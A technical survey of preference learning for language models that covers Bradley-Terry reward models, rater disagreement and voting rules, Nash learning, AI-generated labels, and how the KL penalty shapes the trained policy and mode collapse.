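*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests more directly whether any set of scores with independent errors could produce a judge's choices. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, and each comparison was repeated with different wordings and in both orders. If a single score explained the choices, a model that preferred A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it preferred either of the others. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice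 a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one set of scores.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models sets of choices about which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output. Only 36 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking, meaning that the model favored the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. Only 13 fit an account in which the model draws a ranking at random each time. Bradley-Terry is a special case of that account, because each draw of the errors puts the options in some order, so at least 47 of the 60 sets are incompatible with Bradley-Terry.

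But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across its sets, four of the five models appeared to follow a consistent ranking. A reward model trained on pooled labels could likewise fit the averages well but misrepresent the individual judgments. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent, and moral trade-offs are probably harder to rank than ordinary answers. Even so, these results are strong evidence against treating a model judge's labels as one score plus independent noise. The evidence about individual people is much more favorable to that assumption, though little of it concerns long answers.

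### Whether the order of the answers is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward modeling doesn't need Bradley-Terry, because a reward only has to rank answers correctly. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won or lost its comparison, without the other answer as input, and using the classifier's output as the reward.

Experiments compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs with six base models, using simulated labels of which between 5% and 38% were wrong. For each prompt, a language model wrote 500 answers and the trained reward model picked the one it scored highest (best-of-N sampling). The classifiers generally chose better answers, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

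The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, because changing the distances between scores without reordering them doesn't change which answer wins. It doesn't hold for the KL-regularized objective, which uses expected reward and so depends on those distances as well as the order. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, giving A and C equally often has an expected reward of 5, compared with 1 for always giving B. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, the order is the same, but always giving B has the higher expected reward, 1 compared with 0.75. Bradley-Terry determines the distances between scores only through its assumption about noise.

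Other researchers replace or relax the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model, and methods such as IPO and Nash learning do not require it.

### What a choice leaves out

Raters could also say how much better an answer is, or explain why. The August 2026 survey of complex feedback measured how much this adds in HelpSteer3, a dataset where annotators gave a preference, a numerical score and written comments for each pair. The preference alone captured most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the scores and comments added only a modest amount.

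This supports binary labels less than it seems to, because the target was itself a binary preference, and each annotator's own choice counted toward the majority. A comment that both answers are dangerous would do little to help predict which answer the majority preferred. Given the direction of a preference, however, the comments carried about 0.89 bits of information about its strength, compared with roughly zero when they were shuffled between annotators. The objective requires preference strength, which a single binary choice doesn't record.

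Asking for numbers is an imperfect remedy because annotators who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then r(A) − r(B) must exceed r(C) − r(D).

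They tested the idea by adding such judgments to DPO, deriving them from a dataset scored by language models. One version identified the preferred answer about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest alternative, but it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Another version was less accurate at picking the winner, but its score gaps most closely matched the differences in the original scores. A reward can therefore get better at predicting choices without getting better at measuring the strength of preferences.

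## Whose preferences the reward carries

A preference dataset usually pools the choices of many people, who often disagree. The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed on 77.3%. Wang and colleagues call these rates "notably high", though two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

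An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagree. If all raters share one opinion but pick the better answer 84% of the time, two of them will agree on about 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²). The rate is the same if every rater is consistent but, on each comparison, 84% hold one view and 16% hold the opposite. A single reward can represent the shared opinion in the first case, but in the second, a reward that follows the majority goes against the views of about one in six raters on each comparison.

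### One score for two groups

Suppose that 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, while A serves the other 40% badly.

| Group | Share of raters | Value of A to them | Value of B to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Minority | 40% | −5 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.4 | 0.54 |

If everyone always picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in A's favor. Training on this reward moves the policy toward A, even though A has a much lower average value. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise, and lowering the minority's value from −5 to −500 wouldn't change any labels.

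The averages assume we can compare one person's gains with another's losses, which is controversial. Even without that assumption, the reward describes these raters poorly. It describes someone who wavers between the answers and picks A 60% of the time, but every actual rater has a firm preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical user".

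Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

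The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In a dataset from Anthropic, half the labels record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on all the labels. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

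### The fitted reward as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking answers by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

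The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate, so the answers with higher scores must be those that win more often.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
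|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Dividing by 46, the most points an alternative could get, gives average win rates of 54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A. Two other established rules produce different winners. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority if the majorities form a cycle, elects B. Fitting a reward to such data selects C, so developers who do this have chosen a voting rule, probably without realizing it.

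Voters can also manipulate the Borda count. If two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A claim to rank B, A, C instead, C falls to 23 points and their favorite, B, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

No alternative rule is free of problems. Conitzer and colleagues cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person dictates the result. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the condition about pairs, because C's lead over B depends partly on where voters put A.

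*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists another known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an alternative that beats every other one head to head. This isn't always a defect. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 51%, but B has an average win rate of 74.5%. Everyone puts B first or second, while nearly half put A last, so B seems the better choice.

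*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic failure in reward models that compute each score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. It proves that the Bradley-Terry fit can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The same weights determine all the scores, so improving the fit on disputed pairs can reverse the ranking of an undisputed pair.

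Real reward models also end in a weighted sum, but training adjusts the features too, so it is unclear how often they reverse a unanimous preference in practice. The Borda count never does so when scores are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids the problem, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produces fewer such violations than Bradley-Terry.

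### How much average welfare is at stake

So far the raters have always picked what they liked better. Inconsistent raters can be more informative, because people make more mistakes when they care less about the choice. If the two groups in the first example each followed the Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick A 52% of the time and the minority less than 1% of the time. A would win 32% of comparisons overall, so the fitted reward would favor B, as the averages do.

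Gölz and colleagues study how far this helps. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that the user prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(κ(u(y_1) − u(y_2))), where a larger κ means more consistent choices. (They write κ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

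| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about κ and a multiple of κ² | At least exponential in κ |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| Best possible from one comparison per user | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |

These figures describe how distortion grows when κ is large. The exact bound for Nash learning is (κ/2)(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)). If a user would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6. The bound is then 2.34, so Nash learning would achieve at least 43% of the best possible average. The corresponding bound for RLHF without a KL limit is the square of this, about 5.5.

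No method can do better in general from one comparison per user, because some populations produce uninformative data. Suppose κ is 4.6, 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and the remaining 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the population almost exactly 50–50. The special answer has more than twice the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the labels.

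RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because its rewards depend on which answers raters compared. Suppose that 95% of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 5% value only B, at 1. A has an average utility of 0.19 and B has 0.05, and A beats B in 68% of comparisons between them. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the rewards mainly reflect how often A and B beat C. B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 4.8% of the time, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never produces C, the KL limit effectively leaves the policy a choice between A and B, and RLHF picks B.

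This worst case depends on raters seeing answers very different from those the reference model produces. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from its supervised models, so the mismatch was probably much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be under a KL limit when the answers raters see match those the reference model produces.

### Nash learning from human feedback

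Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then play a game in which each answers the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that its answer wins. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

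maximize over π:  min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Both players have the same options, so the best either can guarantee is to win half the time. A pair of policies that achieve this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Among Conitzer's 23 voters, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so each answer loses to one of the others. The equilibrium policy gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, and no other policy can beat it on average.

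The method keeps the KL term. Writing β for its weight, the first player's payoff becomes:

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

If the opponent's policy is fixed, its KL term is constant, and the player maximizes the usual KL-regularized objective with the reward r(x, y) replaced by the chance that y beats the opponent's answer. At equilibrium both players have the same policy, so in effect the policy maximizes a reward that depends on the policy itself. Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

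As in RLHF, the KL term keeps the policy where the learned model is likely to be accurate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives another reason for caution: the raters may be unrepresentative or make mistakes.

Munos and colleagues propose finding the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each step compares the policy's answers with those from a blend of the policy and the reference policy, then moves the policy slightly toward answers that beat the blend's. In an idealized setting, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so halving β quadruples the bound. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best version won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF baseline. A policy trained only to beat the fixed supervised model won 14.8% of comparisons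 with the same baseline. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, since the two approaches rely on different learned models.

Nash learning has an advantage when raters compare some answers far more often than others. A reward model averages over whatever opponents the dataset contains, but a preference model with enough data learns the win rate of each pair separately. In the example where most comparisons involve C, the preference model would still learn that A beats B.

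Nash learning is harder to optimize, and its target shifts during training. It is also still a form of majority rule. In the two-group example with consistent raters, A beats B 60% of the time, so without a KL term the equilibrium policy would always give A, just as RLHF would. It would also choose the answer that 49% of raters put last over the one that everyone ranks first or second. The distortion bound doesn't rule this out, because it grows without limit as raters approach perfect consistency.

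Each of the 23 voters has a consistent ranking. The cycle appears only when we combine the rankings, so it is a sign of disagreement between people. Surveys, however, tend to present Nash learning as a remedy for inconsistency. Wang and colleagues say that a single score cannot accommodate "inconsistencies in human labeling", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces the method as a way to handle preference cycles.

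### Separating the groups

Another approach is to find the groups first and treat them separately, but this is impossible if the dataset contains only anonymous labels. Suppose that half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the raters flipped coins. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous binary labels are not enough to distinguish lasting differences of opinion from forced choices between answers that people find incomparable, and that no estimator can solve this. Developers would need to record other information, such as which labels came from the same person.

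Liu and colleagues review several methods that try to account for groups. EM-DPO learns a mixture of preference types and a policy for each. MinMax-DPO then looks for a policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group, where regret is the gap between what a group gets and the best it could have had. In the two-group example, it would choose B given the true values, because the minority's regret under A is 5 and the majority's regret under B is only 0.1. However, if raters always pick the answer they like better, even labels sorted by group show only which answer each group prefers, not that one group cares fifty times as much.

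Developers can also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal distortion bound to every group on a list that developers supply in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The method requires information about each user and doesn't help when everyone must receive the same answer.

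Liu and colleagues discuss these methods under data quality, as "data heterogeneity", alongside noisy labels and pairs that are hard to tell apart. This placement suggests that disagreement is a defect in the dataset, although they also warn that ignoring differences between annotators can be unfair to minorities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) instead treats disagreement as central to alignment, which it describes as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

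### When an AI model supplies the labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model to choose between the answers instead. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Wang and colleagues list "AI" as the source of labels for 4 of the 33 methods in their table. The objective looks the same, but the reward now represents a model's judgments, which reflect people's preferences only indirectly.

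Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the method, a model first revises its own answers to fit principles drawn from the list, and the revised answers become examples for fine-tuning. Developers then give a feedback model a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labeled (A) and (B). They record the probability it assigns to each letter and train the reward model on those probabilities.

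A label can therefore be a probability, such as 0.6, instead of a vote for A. The Bradley-Terry model converts 0.6 to a reward gap of about 0.41, the same as in the two-group example. But here the 0.6 reflects one model's uncertainty and need not match the share of people who would prefer A.

Anyone can read a written constitution and object to it, which is hard to do with thousands of separate labels. But the constitution doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting principles, so the weighting depends on the feedback model. If the principles also vary from one comparison to the next and the reward model's input doesn't show which ones applied, they become another form of hidden context.

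Someone must also write the constitution. Anthropic's researchers said they chose the original principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Raters have mostly been recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to take more care in choosing who contributes to both constitutions and preference labels, and suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies.

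### Correcting AI labels

AI labels contain random errors and systematic biases. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the random errors by giving less weight to comparisons between unreliable answers, such as those that a model rarely repeats when asked again. This raised average scores by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 compared with ordinary PPO and DPO. GPT-4o assigned the scores, so the tests could miss any bias it shares with the model that supplied the labels.

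Systematic biases are harder to remove because they don't average out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI judges tend to favor longer answers, answers that appear first and answers from models like themselves. Adding a few human labels doesn't help much. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 50% of the time, but an AI judge does so 70% of the time. Pooling 500 human labels with 10,000 AI labels would still show the longer answer preferred 69% of the time.

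Xia and colleagues instead have the AI judge label the same 500 pairs as the people. The difference between the two sets of labels estimates the bias, here 20 percentage points, which they subtract from the results on the larger dataset. Their version for DPO applies this correction to the training loss. If the human-labeled answers came from a different model, it also reweights them to resemble the AI-labeled ones. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the corrected methods performed nearly as well as training entirely on human labels.

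The small human sample limits the correction's precision. The correction is also meant to recover the probability that a human rater prefers each answer, without distinguishing between raters. In the two-group example, even a perfect correction would restore only the overall 60% preference for A.

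## What staying near the reference model does

The objective combines a reward with a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy follows the reward. Because the objective has an exact solution, we can calculate the penalty's effect before asking whether that effect is what researchers want.

### The tilted policy

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Consider the policy that multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β):

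π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  where Z = sum over all y of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the tilted policy, so called because it tilts the reference distribution toward answers with higher rewards. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z. When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

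E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the last divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The tilted policy π* is therefore the only maximizer, and the maximum value of the objective is β · ln Z. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to describe reinforcement learning as moving the policy toward a target distribution.

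In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The solution depends heavily on β:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.77 |

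At β = 1, Z is 0.6 + 0.3e + 0.1e², or about 2.154, so β · ln Z is 0.767. Computing the objective directly gives the same value, an expected reward of 1.064 minus a divergence of 0.297. Always answering C scores −0.30 at the same β.

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

ln[ π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) ] = ln[ π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ] + [ r(y_1) − r(y_2) ] / β

The coefficient β thus determines which answer is most likely. In the example, it is A when β is above 1.44, B when β is between 0.91 and 1.44, and C when β is below 0.91. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β as a knob for choosing between unlikely answers with high rewards and likely answers with lower ones.

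The policy is hard to compute even when the formula is known. Zeng and colleagues point out that an exact calculation requires knowing every available response. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10^511 sequences of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them.

### What the penalty is for

Raheja and Pochhi say the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, keep answers varied and make the optimization problem well posed. They are right about the last purpose, because the penalized objective has a single solution. Without the penalty, a policy could divide its probability in any proportion among answers tied for the highest reward and still maximize reward.

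The penalty protects less well against errors in the reward. If the reward model scores an answer too high by e, the answer's odds against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of exp(e/β). An error of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, an error of 1.4 is enough to offset a reference probability of one in a million. The penalty protects well only against errors that are small relative to β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that it fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common.

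Staying near the reference model is better at preserving fluency. If a garbled answer is 10^40 times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model, its reward must be about 92β higher to make the two equally likely. This fits the results of Ziegler's team, whose model wrote gibberish without the penalty.

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then rescales. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the result. One could sample from the tilted policy by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. In the example with β = 1, this procedure keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As,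 and the answers it keeps follow the tilted policy exactly.

The mathematics is sound, but the analogy to Bayesian inference is weak in two places. A prior should express how likely an answer is to be good, but the reference probability only reflects how often the reference model gives that answer, so a popular misconception could have a high prior. Halving β also squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice from independent sources. At β = 0.001, one reward score counts as much as a thousand independent scores would at β = 1.

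A trained language model does the same computation for each token whichever token it selects, so an answer that departs from its default takes no more computation than a default answer of the same length. This counts against another reading of the penalty, suggested by the economic theory that Zeng and colleagues draw on, in which the penalty represents the effort of deliberation.

### What the reference must already be

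Staying close to the reference helps only if the reference is already good in ways the reward doesn't measure. When two answers have the same reward, the tilted policy keeps them in their reference proportions at every value of β. Suppose raters don't care whether a medical answer admits uncertainty, and the reference model admits it one time in ten. The trained model should then do so equally often. It keeps habits from pretraining text and the contractors' demonstrations wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between answers.

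The policy also cannot give an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, however high the answer's reward. Language models give almost every string some probability, so in practice the problem is answers so rare that they are never sampled during training.

Even a perfect reward doesn't fully correct a flawed reference. Suppose an automatic check gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference is right 20% of the time. The tilted policy is then right 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1, which suggests that the remaining gap in accuracy matters mainly when β is large. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that some gap always remains when the reference is imperfect. It proposes applying the penalty to the distribution of responses conditional on their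 correctness, so that the policy can become more accurate without being penalized for it.

### When answers lose their variety

Surveys differ from their own sources on whether the penalty preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi use "preference collapse" to mean that, without a penalty, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. They credit this result to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Xiao group that surveyed DPO. The paper does contain the result but describes it as almost trivial. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a policy that maximizes only reward gives that answer every time.

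Xiao, Li and colleagues use "preference collapse" for an effect that occurs with the KL penalty in place. In their example, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the model expresses a 90% preference. At β = 1, the tilted policy's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds under Bradley-Terry. A reference model that favored apples 80 to 20 would therefore produce this result, since 4 × 7/3 gives odds of about 9.3 to 1. One that favored oranges 80 to 20 would instead lower the policy's preference for apples to 37%. As the reference model approaches certainty, the policy does too, almost regardless of what raters prefer.

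To see whether real reference models are this lopsided, the team sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is the cause, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below one.

This explanation also means that lopsided odds between two exact wordings don't establish that the model ignores a minority opinion. There are many more ways to word a long answer than a short one, so a model could recommend coffee and tea equally often even if one particular paragraph about coffee is a thousand times less likely than one particular sentence about tea.

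The formula settles when each account of collapse is right:

| Condition | What the tilted policy does |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Gives only the top-scoring answers |
| Small β, unequal rewards | Gives the top-scoring answer almost every time |
| Equal rewards, any β | Keeps the answers in their reference proportions |
| Large β | Stays about as varied, or as narrow, as the reference |

The formula also resolves the conflict between Raheja and Pochhi's two explanations of mode collapse. A weak penalty causes collapse when rewards differ, while a strong penalty only preserves collapse already present in the reference. A moderate penalty can make answers more varied than they are under the reference. In the three-answer example, entropy rises from 0.90 nats under the reference to 1.09 at β = 1, close to the maximum of 1.10, before falling almost to zero at β = 0.1.

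*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every answer some probability, the tilted policy does too. This doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because those probabilities can be extremely small. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example would give answer A about once in 80 million responses.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse follows from the objective under common settings, even with perfect optimization. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the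 base model.

That experiment shows more collapse than the formula predicts. The two numbers had equal rewards, so the ideal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between them and never favored the less likely one. Randomness or other features of training must have contributed. The calculation for small β supports their thesis more strongly.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a compatible argument, that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it. The paper divides each answer's reward by the probability of its outcome. Without a KL term, the resulting policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward. In the example, B would get a third of the probability and C two thirds. Developers then don't need the KL term to prevent collapse, and it only controls how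 close this policy stays to the reference.

### Other penalties

Would a different measure of distance help? The objective's divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is known as the reverse KL divergence. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. A common rule of thumb is that minimizing the reverse version concentrates a distribution on a few peaks, while minimizing the forward version spreads it over all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule doesn't transfer directly to penalties. With a forward penalty, the best policy is:

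π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, this policy produces C 94% of the time and A and B about 3% each, so it keeps more variety than the usual penalty. It can also give some probability to top-scoring answers that the reference never produces. But among answers the reference can produce, those with equal rewards keep their reference proportions.

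Xiao, Li and colleagues make this point more broadly about f-divergences, a family that includes both forms of KL. Under any of them, the reference probability still multiplies the result, so changing the divergence doesn't remove the reference's bias. GX-Chen and colleagues originally said that variety depends more on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities than on the type of KL. The conference abstract of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, gives the type of regularizer a larger role, listing it among four factors that jointly determine the target. The example above supports the revised wording.

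Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus rather than a different divergence. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, which matches the raters' Bradley-Terry preferences. On its own, the bonus would also favor the vast number of meaningless strings, so they apply it only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

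The mismatch measure is close to what the method optimizes, so a lower mismatch doesn't show that people like the answers more. In one comparison at β = 0.1, the average response also grew from 131 to 256 tokens and became slightly less fluent by the team's own measure. Matching preferences isn't always desirable, either. If the only possible answers are one true and one false, and 30% of raters prefer the false one, a policy that matches their preferences will give the false answer 30% of the time.

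GX-Chen and colleagues instead alter the reward. Among answers above a quality threshold, their method raises the rewards of those less likely under the reference, by just enough to make all of these answers equally likely in the solution. With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 experiment produced both numbers about equally often. On creative chat prompts, the version with a forward penalty averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and the standard method GRPO, and it scored higher on a reward model not used in training. However, one measure of variety in meaning remained below the base model's. The method also treats every answer above the threshold as equally good, so setting the threshold requires another judgment about what people want.

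*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that penalizing drift from the reference model doesn't stop a policy from settling on one high-reward answer. Its method trains the policy to match a target distribution over a group of sampled answers, using an approximation to forward KL.

### Closeness and forgetting

A model that moves far from its starting point may also lose abilities that the new reward doesn't test, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which scores several fresh answers to each prompt relative to one another, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained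 dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated tasks, such as coding and common-sense reasoning for the language model.

Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing older abilities. The best predictor of this forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models.

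The team tested rival explanations in a smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit.

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in weights | 34% to 58% |
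| Change in internal activations | 52% to 55% |

The team also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that forgetting depends on the choice of labels and not just the algorithm.

The tilted policy helps explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the reference model even without a penalty. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the tilted policy approaches the reference model restricted to its successful answers as β approaches zero. Of all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. *How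 RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a related account, in which reinforcement learning strengthens all the successful strategies a model already has, while supervised training strengthens only the demonstrated ones. But reinforcement learning doesn't always perform better, since a Qwen3 model trained on demonstrations from a larger Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement-learned models on a difficult science test.

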